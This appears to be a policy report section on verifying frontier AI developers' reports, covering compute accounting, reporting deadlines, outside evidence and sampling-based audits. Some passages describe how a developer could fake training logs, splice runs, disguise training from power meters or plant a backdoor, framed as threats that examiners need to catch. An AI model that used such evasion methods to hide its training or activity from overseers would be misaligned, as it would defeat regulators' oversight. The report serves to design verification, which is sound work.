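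| Changes since the last report | New capabilities, tools, permissions and safeguards | Delaney and colleagues | Mostly explanation |

Even compute needs a common counting rule. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The Commerce proposal counted each multiply-and-add as two operations, in line with industry practice. A developer that counted it as one would report half as much compute, and the smallest developer in the invented case could have made this mistake innocently. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the study for the European Commission, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's weights, unless a clear rule excludes it.

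Incident counts are the figures most likely to mislead. A developer that monitors its models closely will notice more incidents than one that hardly looks, so the most careful company may report the most. It is more useful to know when each incident happened and when the company noticed it, because the gap between the two shows how well the monitoring works.

The form also has to specify how minor a reportable incident can be. The head of the SI Force, Jay Clayton, said in October that it was considering compulsory incident reports. He cited a case, described in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so the case would probably not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident.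 Delaney and colleagues want a low bar for reporting misbehaviour inside the company, since small cases may be early warnings. A regulator could require companies to report serious incidents at once and minor ones in the quarterly report. The SI Force's recommendations are due in early February 2027.

The explanatory fields are still worth having, because an examiner could use a safety case to prepare questions and check a year later whether its assumptions had held. But a regulator should not score the quality of explanations and rank developers by the results. The ranking would favour the companies with the best writers, and the scores would look more objective than they were.

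### When a developer knows enough to report

A developer can estimate its training compute more reliably as it moves from planning to training. Once it has committed the chips, it can calculate the total from their number, their speed and the length of the run. For example, 30,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 100 days will perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. The developer has a measured figure only when the run ends, and post-training will add to it.

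*Training Compute Thresholds* proposes that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. There is a good case for this timing, because earlier reports would include many plans that the company later changed or dropped, and later ones would reach the regulator when much of the training was over. Committing thousands of chips also leaves a trail of contracts and internal approvals, so a company would find it hard to claim afterwards that it had not yet decided.

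Under the EU AI Act's two-week deadline, a developer that committed its chips a week before the run would have to send its notice within a week of starting it. But the study says the law needs to be clearer about what counts as reasonable certainty. A developer might argue that it could not be certain until the run had passed 10^25 operations.

The delay that argument would cause depends on the size of the run. At a steady pace, a 100-day run of 10^26 operations passes the 10^25 threshold on day 10, so the notice is due by day 24. A 100-day run that ends 5% above the threshold passes it on about day 95, so the notice is not due until day 109, after training has finished. A definition tied to when chips are committed would remove this difference.

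An early notice can include the developer's name, its planned compute and its security arrangements, but not test results, because the model does not exist yet. The second important moment is the start of internal use, which can come long before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. A report due at release would have come only after these periods of internal use.

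Delaney and colleagues therefore tie reports to changes in risk. The developer first checks whether the system is riskier than anything the company has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If it is, the developer checks whether anything has undermined the last safety case, such as a gain in ability or a serious incident. If something has, or if there is no safety case yet, the developer has 14 days to send a new or updated one. If nothing has, the developer still reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up.

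Fourteen days is a long time at this stage, and would have been a third of Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use. ARI would allow four business days from the discovery of a "material" shift in how far AI has automated the company's research. It borrowed the system from American securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly accounts and report major events in between. The shorter deadline is only useful if developers know what counts as material. Investors and courts have had decades to work that out for company accounts, but for AI research a regulator would do better to start with a number, such as a doubling of the share of compute used for autonomous work.

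These dates could fit into one schedule. Developers would send a short notice when they committed the chips for a training run, a full report when internal use began, and an update every quarter. Urgent incidents would have their own deadline. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed risk assessments at the start of training and the start of internal use, so at least one company seems to think those two dates are practical.

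### Run, model or company

The Commerce proposal counted each training run separately. Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and then 0.4 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. The finished model used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the limit, but neither stage is above it if the developer treats them as separate runs. BIS defined training broadly enough to include reinforcement learning, but did not say that companies had to add the stages together. The EU and California avoid this problem by counting all the training that went into a model.

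A model is also an awkward unit because developers can make a capable one without a large training run, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out. In distillation, for example, a small model learns to imitate a large one and gains much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Reasoning models also use a lot of computing power when they answer questions, which does not count as training. Two models with the same abilities can therefore fall on different sides of a threshold based on training compute. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but lawmakers removed that provision in March 2026 in favour of California's wording.

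Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made a more basic criticism of compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that they were likely to fail as protection because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and because people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Her objection matters less for a reporting duty, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork. But the regulator would not receive a report on a dangerous model below the threshold.

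The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. ARI also wants to move to one eventually. Regulators could use a capability test to decide who files a full report at the start of internal use, and this could extend the requirement to distilled models. They could not use it to decide who sends a notice before training, because there would be no model to test yet.

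In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed dropping thresholds from its limits on American investment in foreign AI companies, mainly Chinese ones. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that the current rules sort investments partly by training compute. The Treasury now says that no single measure or threshold can distinguish advanced models, and would ban covered investment in any company that develops an AI system, including companies that build a product on someone else's model. An investment ban can be that broad if the government is willing to lose the business. A reporting duty that broad would overwhelm the regulator with reports from thousands of small firms, so the duty needs some filter, even a crude one.

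The third possibility is to regulate the company. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should apply to large developers based on what those companies are and do, such as how much they spend on AI research, instead of the features of each model. Many of the facts in a common report are about the company. The same security team usually protects every model, and the same managers decide how much research to hand over to AI. A company would also still have to report if it completely changed its training methods.

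Spending is also a flawed trigger, because a large company may spend billions on AI that poses little danger, while a small one with a better method may build something dangerous for much less. ARI combines compute and spending in a plan that covers a company if it has started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Requiring both conditions exempts small firms, but it also exempts a rich developer whose models all stay just under the compute threshold. Making either condition sufficient would close that gap, but it would also bring in more companies that pose little risk.

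Continuous training is the hardest case for a report on each run. A developer that updates its main model every week, using 5 × 10^24 operations each time, would reach 10^26 operations in 20 weeks, though no single update comes near that total. The developer could report each quarter's opening total, the amount added and the closing total, as on a bank statement, instead of dating a run. Delaney and colleagues add a sensible shortcut for companies with many similar versions of a model, which is to report on the riskiest version and explain why the same argument covers the others.

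A common report could cover both companies and individual training runs. Each developer would file a company section every quarter, covering security, internal use, incidents and ongoing updates to existing models, and a run section for each large new run, with its compute, data and test results. In the invented case, five developers with twelve runs a year between them would file 20 company sections and 12 run sections annually. Every run section would name the model the run started from, so officials could add up the compute across several runs and see when a supposedly small run was the latest stage of a very large one.

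## How a regulator can check the reported figures

Most of a common report is hard to check without visiting the company. Training compute is the main exception, because there are two ways to calculate it and computing on this scale leaves traces with cloud providers, chip makers and electricity companies. A regulator can therefore catch a careless or wildly false compute figure without a visit. It will probably miss a moderate lie if the company tells it consistently, and an unreported run is even harder to find.

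### Two ways to count the operations

The first method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × share of peak speed achieved

The last factor is needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the study for the European Commission, says that training a language model typically achieves 20% to 60% of the peak.

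The second method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mainly the network's weights. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much work, or four operations per parameter, because at every layer the software calculates how the error depends on both the layer's parameters and its inputs. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter for each token. Some models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only part of the network for each token, so only the parameters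 in that part, called active parameters, count.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is far behind today's frontier, but it is a good example because Meta published all the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The second formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's own figure.

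That formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. About 5% of Llama's training used very long texts. A detailed count in the Commission's study includes this work and comes to 4.06 × 10^25 operations, which differs from the formula's result by only about 6%. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, puts training this model on a single text at 2.17 × 10^16 operations. If each text is 8,192 tokens long, as in NVIDIA's worked example, Llama's training data would make up about 1.9 billion texts, and the total would be 4.1 × 10^25 operations.

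For the hardware method, Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100 chip-hours. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. In the main configuration, with 16,384 chips, each chip achieved about 400 trillion, or 41% of the peak. At that speed, 30.84 million chip-hours produce 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

This is 17% more than the short formula gives. Downtime may explain some of the gap. Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions in 54 days and reported that useful training took up just over 90% of the elapsed time. If the chip-hours include this downtime, the estimate falls to 4.0 × 10^25. Some of the chip-hours may also have been used for post-training.

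### What a comparison can settle

The Llama estimates agree closely because Meta disclosed how fast its chips ran. Someone who knew only the chip-hours, and assumed that the chips achieved between 20% and 60% of their peak speed, would estimate between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 operations. An H100's peak speed is also twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an official who used the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit training run would double the estimate.

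When analysts have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can give estimates that differ by up to a factor of two. The Commission's study suggests treating a more than tenfold gap as evidence that a company has broken the rules. If the gap is smaller, such as fourfold, the regulator should ask for the inputs to both formulas before drawing a conclusion. Companies may resist giving the number of parameters and tokens, which they often treat as trade secrets, but they tend to be less protective of their hardware figures.

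Companies can also disagree honestly about what to count. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, accepts any method if the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. Providers must include the computing used to generate private training data with another model, even if they later threw the data away. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of the larger model used in distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, which gives the industry's view, also excludes discarded versions of a model and accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. A company's chip-hours may include much of this excluded work, so an honest hardware estimate can be well above an honest formula estimate.

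Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that the industry's rules would let developers leave out large parts of their work. They point to DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model but did not include the cost of training R1, the more powerful model that V3 had learned from. They want developers to file an itemised account that lists and justifies each estimate and exemption. This would be a useful attachment to a common report because officials could see which items explained the gap between the two estimates.

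Casper and colleagues also recommend counting money separately from compute, partly to guard against error or fraud. If a company rented its chips at $2 an hour, Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours would cost about $62 million. A company that reported those hours but had invoices for $120 million would have to explain the difference.

Cross-checking is least useful near a threshold. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. With a 30% error, the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25. A hardware estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 would not settle whether the run crossed the threshold, since it is only 1.5 times the reported figure. A regulator could avoid many of these disputes by requiring a short report from any developer whose estimate exceeds half the threshold.

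The smallest developer in the invented case reported half its true compute. If it had also halved its token count and its chip-hours, the two formulas would have agreed. The regulator could then have found the lie only by sending examiners to read the stored logs and checkpoints, or by getting a figure from someone other than the developer.

### Evidence from outside the company

Six kinds of outside evidence could help. Each has different weaknesses when a developer owns its data centres or operates abroad.

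| Evidence | Who holds it | What it shows | If the developer owns its data centres | If the developer is abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Cloud providers | How many chips a customer rented, for how long and how they were connected | No independent record | Foreign providers or governments must cooperate |
| Electricity use | Utilities and data-centre owners | Roughly how many chip-hours a site could have run | The utility still has the total for the site | Foreign utilities or governments must cooperate |
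| Chip sales | Chip makers and resellers | The most computing a buyer could have done | Most useful here | Depends on where the seller is |
| Identity checks | Cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of computing power | Do not apply | Foreign providers may be outside the rules |
| Satellite images | Governments and commercial suppliers | Where the largest data centres are | Work equally well | Work equally well |
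| Performance | Anyone who can test the model | A rough guess at its training compute | Works equally well | Works if the regulator can get access to the model |

#### Cloud records

Cloud providers' billing records already contain much of the information a regulator needs to check the reported figures. The providers hold a great deal of it on at least two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* cites estimates by the bank Jefferies that the two companies together produced about 45% of Google Cloud's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Their share was about 25% at Microsoft's Azure and 6% at Amazon Web Services.

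A provider's records usually give an upper limit on how many of its chip-hours a developer used for training. A developer that rented 10 million chip-hours cannot have used more than that from the provider for training, but it may have used most of them to answer customers' questions. The regulator can also check how the chips were connected, because a customer that had tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for several weeks was probably training a large model. The regulator would need records from all of a developer's providers to work out a total.

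Cloud records are much less independent when the provider and the developer belong to the same company, as at Google. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own machines, so no outside provider could have confirmed the 30.84 million GPU-hours it reported. Even a separate provider may be reluctant to upset customers that bring in nearly half its revenue, although falsifying an invoice would be much more serious than keeping quiet.

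According to the Commission's study, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need American help to get the records. The study suggests that developers could instead volunteer the records as proof of their figures. This would be a very small burden for an honest developer, and a refusal would at least give the regulator a reason to ask more questions.

#### Electricity

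An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 30.84 million chip-hours at full power would use about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, before counting cooling and other equipment. If the utility's meter recorded only 10 gigawatt-hours at the site during training, the reported chip-hours would almost certainly be too high. If it recorded 60, either the site did a lot of other work or the company under-reported its training.

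An energy figure can help confirm a company's reported chip-hours only if it comes from a meter, not if the company derived it from those same chip-hours. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption, but a company can estimate this by multiplying chip-hours by watts per chip. Meta seems to have calculated its carbon emissions this way, because its model card lists three Llama 3.1 models of very different sizes, and the emissions for each come to about 0.29 tons per thousand chip-hours.

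#### Chip sales and identity checks

A regulator can use chip sales to estimate the maximum computation a company could perform on its own machines. A company with 2,000 H100s, running at the speed Meta achieved, could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in a year. The regulator could then rule out a run of 10^26 operations unless the company had also rented chips. For the biggest companies, the maximum is too high to be useful. Meta publicly announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s, enough to repeat the Llama run in less than four days.

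The Commission's study raises the possibility of requiring chip makers to disclose large sales, but notes that most of these companies are outside the EU. Owners can also resell chips or rent them out, so a list of sales would soon need updating.

When companies rent computing power, cloud providers would have to find out who their largest customers are, much as banks check customers' identities to prevent money laundering. President Biden's now-defunct executive order on AI required a basic version of this for foreign customers who trained highly capable models on American cloud services. A regulator could use these checks to decide whom to question, but not to establish whether a customer trained a reportable model.

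#### Satellite images and model performance

Satellite images are valuable for checking data centres abroad because a regulator can obtain them without the cooperation of anyone there, but they do not show what the chips inside are calculating. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) says that the largest data centres are too big and use too much power to escape detection by satellite and electricity grid monitoring, although training spread over many small sites would be harder to detect.

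A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its test results, because researchers have measured how prediction errors fall as compute rises. The Commission's study suggests spot checks of this kind on models that developers report as well below the threshold. The estimate depends on an assumption about training methods. If a developer has found a method that needs half as much compute, the regulator's estimate will be twice the true figure, so a surprisingly high score is only weak evidence of a false report. The check also requires access to the model, which outsiders rarely have if the developer uses it only internally.

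### Finding a run that nobody reported

These checks are easier when a developer has reported the run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes between checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared run might take place in a large data centre that the regulator doesn't know about, or among thousands of legitimate jobs in one it knows well. Satellite images, electricity data and chip sales mainly help to find unknown data centres.

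Researchers have proposed "compute accounting" for known data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could document every job its chips performed and show that the jobs add up to the data centre's full capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the developer only has to account for a large enough share of the chip-hours.

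Suppose a data centre has 16,384 H100s, which could work for 35.4 million chip-hours in 90 days. The developer declares a run the size of Llama's, which leaves about 4.5 million chip-hours unexplained. At Llama's speed, the chips could perform at most 6.6 × 10^24 operations in those hours. A single secret run that used all of them would not reach the EU's threshold on its own.

This gets harder as companies grow. A developer with 350,000 H100s has about 3.1 billion chip-hours a year, and 6.9 million are enough for a run of 10^25 operations. The developer would have to account for 99.8% of its chip-hours to rule out such a run. With a threshold of 10^26, it would have to account for about 97.7%, which is still demanding but leaves ten times as much room for downtime and small jobs.

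The regulator also needs a reason to believe the list of jobs. One proposal is to repeat part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and see whether it gives the same result. This could confirm that the job happened, and so stop a developer from inventing a job to cover up a secret run. Repeating a thousandth of the Llama run would take 1,024 chips about 30 hours.

Two papers from 2026 test ways to recognise training from physical measurements, without looking at a company's code or data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that NVIDIA chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine chip models and trained a program to tell AI training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised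 jobs. The largest tests used eight chips, a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster.

Even at the higher accuracy, false alarms would be a problem. The program wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training. If a cloud provider ran 1,000 jobs and ten of them were training, the program would probably flag all ten, along with about 30 that were not. A provider could limit false alarms by checking only jobs large enough to matter. It is also well placed to take the readings, because it controls the machines its customers rent. A developer that owns its machines could tamper with the readings, so the regulator would need tamper-resistant chips.

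The method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a power meter outside the developer's control, so it does not rely on the developer's chips. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Meta's engineers reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama (quoted by the programmer Willison). To detect these swings, the meter would have to take at least two readings a second, much more often than a billing meter does.

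In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues' method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. A day has 288 such periods, so a regulator would get about three false alarms a day from each site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the readings over a whole day. This reduced false alarms to 0.1%, and the method still caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried. In small training experiments, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result.

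The results are promising, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm. The meter detects training but doesn't measure how many operations it takes, so a developer that trains openly all year could hide an extra run among the declared ones.

### What regulators can use now

The most ambitious proposals would have the chips log their own activity for inspectors to read. The Commission's study says that the technology for this is not available yet, and that a complete system would need a worldwide effort by governments, chip makers, cloud providers and developers. A regulator checking reports in 2027 will therefore have to rely on documents.

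The EU is in a fairly good position to ask for the data needed for these checks, because the technical documentation that the AI Office can request must cover training compute, training time and energy use, even for models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The office could also ask for both compute estimates, the inputs to each and the site's electricity bills. Developers would not have to send a separate log for every chip. The study recommends accepting averages for the whole cluster, since something breaks about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

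To find undeclared runs, regulators still depend mainly on whistleblowers and on knowing which companies have enough chips. They could get a simple version of compute accounting by having companies add two figures to the company section of the common report, the total chip-hours available that quarter and the chip-hours used by each of the largest jobs. A company could lie, but it would have to invent work to explain the missing hours, and examiners could compare its account with electricity meter readings.

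## How to choose what to examine

Checks on paper can miss a consistent lie, so it matters which runs the examiners visit. If the regulator in the invented case chose three of the twelve reports at random to examine, it would probably miss a single false one. Random selection works much better inside a company, because examiners can draw from thousands of records.

### The odds of picking a false report

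Suppose d out of N reports are false, and the regulator examines n reports at random. The chance of including at least one false report is:

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no false report. There are 220 ways to choose three reports from twelve. If one report is false, 165 of the 220 choices leave it out, so the chance of including it is 25%. If two are false, 120 choices leave out both, so the chance of including at least one is 45%.

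| Reports examined, out of 12 | One false | Two false | Three false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 45% | 62% |
| 6 | 50% | 77% | 91% |
| 9 | 75% | 95% | over 99% |
| 11 | 92% | 100% | 100% |

The regulator would have to examine 11 of the 12 to have a 90% chance of catching a single false report. Examiners may also look at a false report and believe it. If they recognise a false report 80% of the time, three random examinations would catch a single false report only 20% of the time. A developer that filed one false report every year would then have about an even chance of going undetected for three years.

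Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with containers of uranium and plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert such material to weapons. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, explain that the agency measures its sampling by the chance of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to yield a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb. The usual rule for the sample size is:

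n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

β is the chance of missing every defect that the inspectors are willing to accept. Suppose a store has 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and a bomb takes 8 kilograms. Someone would have to empty at least four containers, so d is 4. If the inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all four, they need to check 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or about 44 containers.

For 12 reports and the same 10%, the rule gives 11 examinations if one report is false, which matches the exact formula. If two are false, it gives 9, one more than necessary.

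An AI regulator could borrow the idea of starting from the smallest violation that matters and working out how many items it would affect, but for training runs the answer is often one. The IAEA's rule assumes that every item weighs the same, and Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that this is generally untrue of nuclear material. Training runs vary far more in size. A developer that wanted to hide 10^26 operations could leave them all out of its report on one very large run, while a developer with only small runs might have to falsify ten reports. It therefore makes sense to examine the largest runs every time and sample only the rest at random.

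### Sampling inside a run

Suppose examiners divide the logs of one training run into 10,000 segments, and the company has altered 1% of them. If the examiners check 300 segments at random, or 3% of the logs, they have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered segment, because the chance of missing them all is roughly 0.99^300, or 5%. These chances would be almost the same with a million segments if 1% were still altered, because they depend almost entirely on the share altered and the number checked.

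If the company has altered only one segment, the same 300 checks have a 3% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore good at catching a lie that affects many segments, such as leaving out half the training, but bad at catching a single act, such as deleting one alarm or planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave).

Examiners could sample at least five kinds of record:

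| Record | What examiners could do with it | What it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Repeat the training between two of them | Training that differs from the report |
| Machine logs | Match them with the list of jobs and the electricity bill | Missing chip-hours |
| Data batches | Compare the contents with the declared sources | Widespread use of an undeclared source |
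| Evaluation transcripts | Mark the answers again, or rerun the questions | Wrong scores, or easier test conditions than reported |
| Safety decisions | Trace an approval back to the evidence available that day | Approvals before the tests had finished |

Large samples also let examiners estimate how common a fault is. If they regraded 400 evaluation transcripts and found mistakes in 20, the error rate for the whole set would probably be between 3% and 7%.

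A random sample can only include what is on the list it is drawn from, and a developer that compiles a list of transcripts specially for the examiners can leave out the alarming ones. Examiners should instead draw from records that the company keeps for its own purposes, such as the log of the software that assigns jobs to chips, and check those records for gaps in the numbering.

### Repeating part of a training run

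Checkpoints are especially useful because examiners can repeat the training between them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes this as a way to enforce rules on large training runs. It adapts "proof of learning", a 2021 method for a developer to prove that it trained a particular model. The developer keeps its checkpoints, its settings and the order in which it used the training data. The examiner picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, loads the first, trains on the same data in the same order, and checks whether the result is close to the second.

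Shavit also suggested inspecting chips at random. Software built into each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer would have to show which training run the fingerprint came from. Larger runs use more chips, so inspectors need fewer samples to find one that was used. For a company with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculated that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run at least twice as large as a limit of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. With a limit near the compute used to train GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 operations, it would take more than 24,000 inspections a year. Once chips can keep such records, inspectors could also use them to expose undeclared runs.

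Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) write in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that repeated every run in full would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. They therefore looked for tests that needed little enough computation to use on every segment of a run. Their main test relies on a model doing unusually well, for a while, on text it has just learned from. If a developer says it used certain texts in the seventh segment, the model should suddenly improve on those texts between the checkpoints before and after that segment. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

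In experiments, mostly on a small language model from 2019, the test exposed checkpoints that nobody had trained and data that the developer had claimed to use but skipped. It could not detect undisclosed extra data, because an examiner would not know which texts to try. But the extra data made the weights change unusually far in the segment where it was used, so an examiner would know which segment to repeat. Neither check would detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

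Nuclear inspectors also combine tests that take little effort with tests that take a lot. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan* covers three types of measurement and how to use several in one inspection. The more sensitive the measurement, the fewer items inspectors can apply it to.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, calculated the chance of catching a developer that reported training it never carried out. If the missing training is a share s of the reported total, and an examiner repeats k randomly chosen segments, that chance is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. When 10% of the run is faked, repeating 29 segments is enough for a 95% chance.

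A test of this approach used ten segments per run. According to the formula, at most 35% of runs with a tenth faked should have passed. Between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of model, and the highest figure was mostly due to unlucky draws. No run passed when half of it was fake. However, the largest models tested had about 500,000 parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 800,000 times larger.

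The same experiments show why examiners should not rely on statistics that a developer supplies. The forgers filled the gaps in their records with statistics from the genuine part of the run, plus a little noise. Three detection programs could hardly distinguish these runs from honestly reported ones.

The examiner also has to keep the draw secret until the company has committed to a final version of its records. The company can commit by handing over a short code calculated from the records, which will no longer match if anyone changes them. If the examiner announces the picks while training is still going on, the company will know when the last selected segment has passed and can safely fake the records for later ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same small, independent chance of selection, so that earlier picks give no clue about later ones.

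Repeating an honestly reported segment of training may not give exactly the same result, because chips round their results and tiny differences build up. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) try to reproduce the chips' arithmetic so that auditors can allow for these differences. Until that works for large training runs, examiners have to decide how big a difference to accept. In *SciCheck*, one partly faked segment passed because the limit was too loose.

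Exact matches are more realistic for a model's answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that NVIDIA chips can reproduce a model's output exactly if the software avoids one class of operations and the developer has recorded details such as the chip model, the exact weights and how the chips shared the work. Examiners could then rerun a sample of safety-test questions and expect identical answers.

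Shorter segments reduce how much of the run the examiner has to repeat. Repeating 300 of 10,000 segments means redoing 3% of the run, while repeating 300 of a million means redoing only 0.03%. The chance of finding a false segment is the same in both cases if the same share of segments is false. But a checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, so storing a million of them is impractical. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat one long segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often, so that the examiner has to redo only a short piece of it.

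Repeating randomly chosen segments is particularly unlikely to catch a splice, in which a developer joins the end of one run to the beginning of another to hide what happened earlier, because every segment except the join is genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends running tests that need little compute on all segments. It also warns that a developer could write "training" code that copies in weights prepared earlier. Such code would give the right result every time, so examiners have to read the code as well as run it.

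Reinforcement learning is the largest gap. Choi and colleagues' protocol requires the developer to fix the training data and its order in advance, which is impossible here because the model generates much of the data during training. The gap becomes more serious as developers use more reinforcement learning.

### Scoring runs for risk

For the risk-focused part of the sample, the regulator could score every report on five signals and start with the highest totals.

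| Signal | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Under twice the threshold | Two to ten times | More than ten times |
| Capability jump | About what the compute suggests | Somewhat better | Far better |
| Internal use | None | Staff use it as an assistant | It writes training code or does research by itself |
| Past errors | None known | A late or corrected report | A false statement |
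| Conflicting figures | Compute estimates within a factor of two | A two- to tenfold gap | More than a tenfold gap |

The points are only a starting place. Some signals, such as compute estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten, should probably lead to an examination whatever the total.

In the invented case, the two runs that staff picked for risk might score 5 and 4, while the false report from the smallest developer scores 0. That developer reported 1.5 times the threshold when the true figure was three times. It had no internal use of the model and no past errors, and its compute estimates agreed with each other because it had halved all the inputs. The model was slightly better than the reported compute suggested, but a twofold difference in compute is hard to see in test results. An honest report would have earned one point for compute, so the false figure also lowered the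 developer's score.

Scores have this blind spot because several of the signals come from the developer's own report. A developer that nobody has examined has no known errors, so the signal for past errors keeps its score low and it stays unexamined. A list of signals also reflects the dangers people already know about, so all five might miss a small, cheap model with an unexpected ability to design toxins.

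Random selection does not depend on how well the scores identify false reports. Suppose one of twelve reports is false, and the regulator examines the two highest-scoring runs plus one drawn at random from the other ten. If the false report ranks in the top two 40% of the time, the chance of examining it is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46%, compared with 25% for three random picks. But if the developer knows how to make the report look ordinary, it may never rank in the top two, and the chance falls to the 10% provided by the random pick.

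### What happened in tax, pollution and auditing

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, has used both random and targeted selection. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes a research programme that drew about 15,000 tax returns a year at random, within groups based on income and tax credits, and checked them almost line by line. Most of the agency's other audits were meant to recover money, and the IRS chose them partly with a scoring formula built only from the random audits. Targeted audits would have been a poor basis for the formula, since they cover only returns that already looked suspicious.

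Working with the IRS, Henderson and colleagues tested whether one method could both choose which tax returns to audit and estimate the average underpayment across all returns. They took random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were known, and had different methods each choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

Random audits found $12.7 million in unpaid tax over the whole period, and 53% of them found practically nothing. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment found $43.6 million, and 37% of those audits found practically nothing, but the resulting estimates of the average were off by 16.4%.

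Their own method sorts returns into groups by predicted risk and draws more often from the riskier ones. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the results can still represent the whole population. For example, a return with a one-in-ten chance stands for ten returns. This method found $41.5 million, nearly as much as pure targeting, and its estimates were off by only 0.4% on average. However, individual estimates varied about twice as much as with random selection, so a single year's figure could still be badly wrong.

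An AI regulator can combine the two kinds of selection in this way, but it has far too few cases to make the same kind of estimates. In the invented case, the smallest developer's run had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so it would represent ten runs. Because its report was false, the regulator would estimate that there were ten false reports, whereas a true report would have led to an estimate of zero. With only a dozen runs, the regulator should use random selection to find surprises and should not try to measure how common false reports are.

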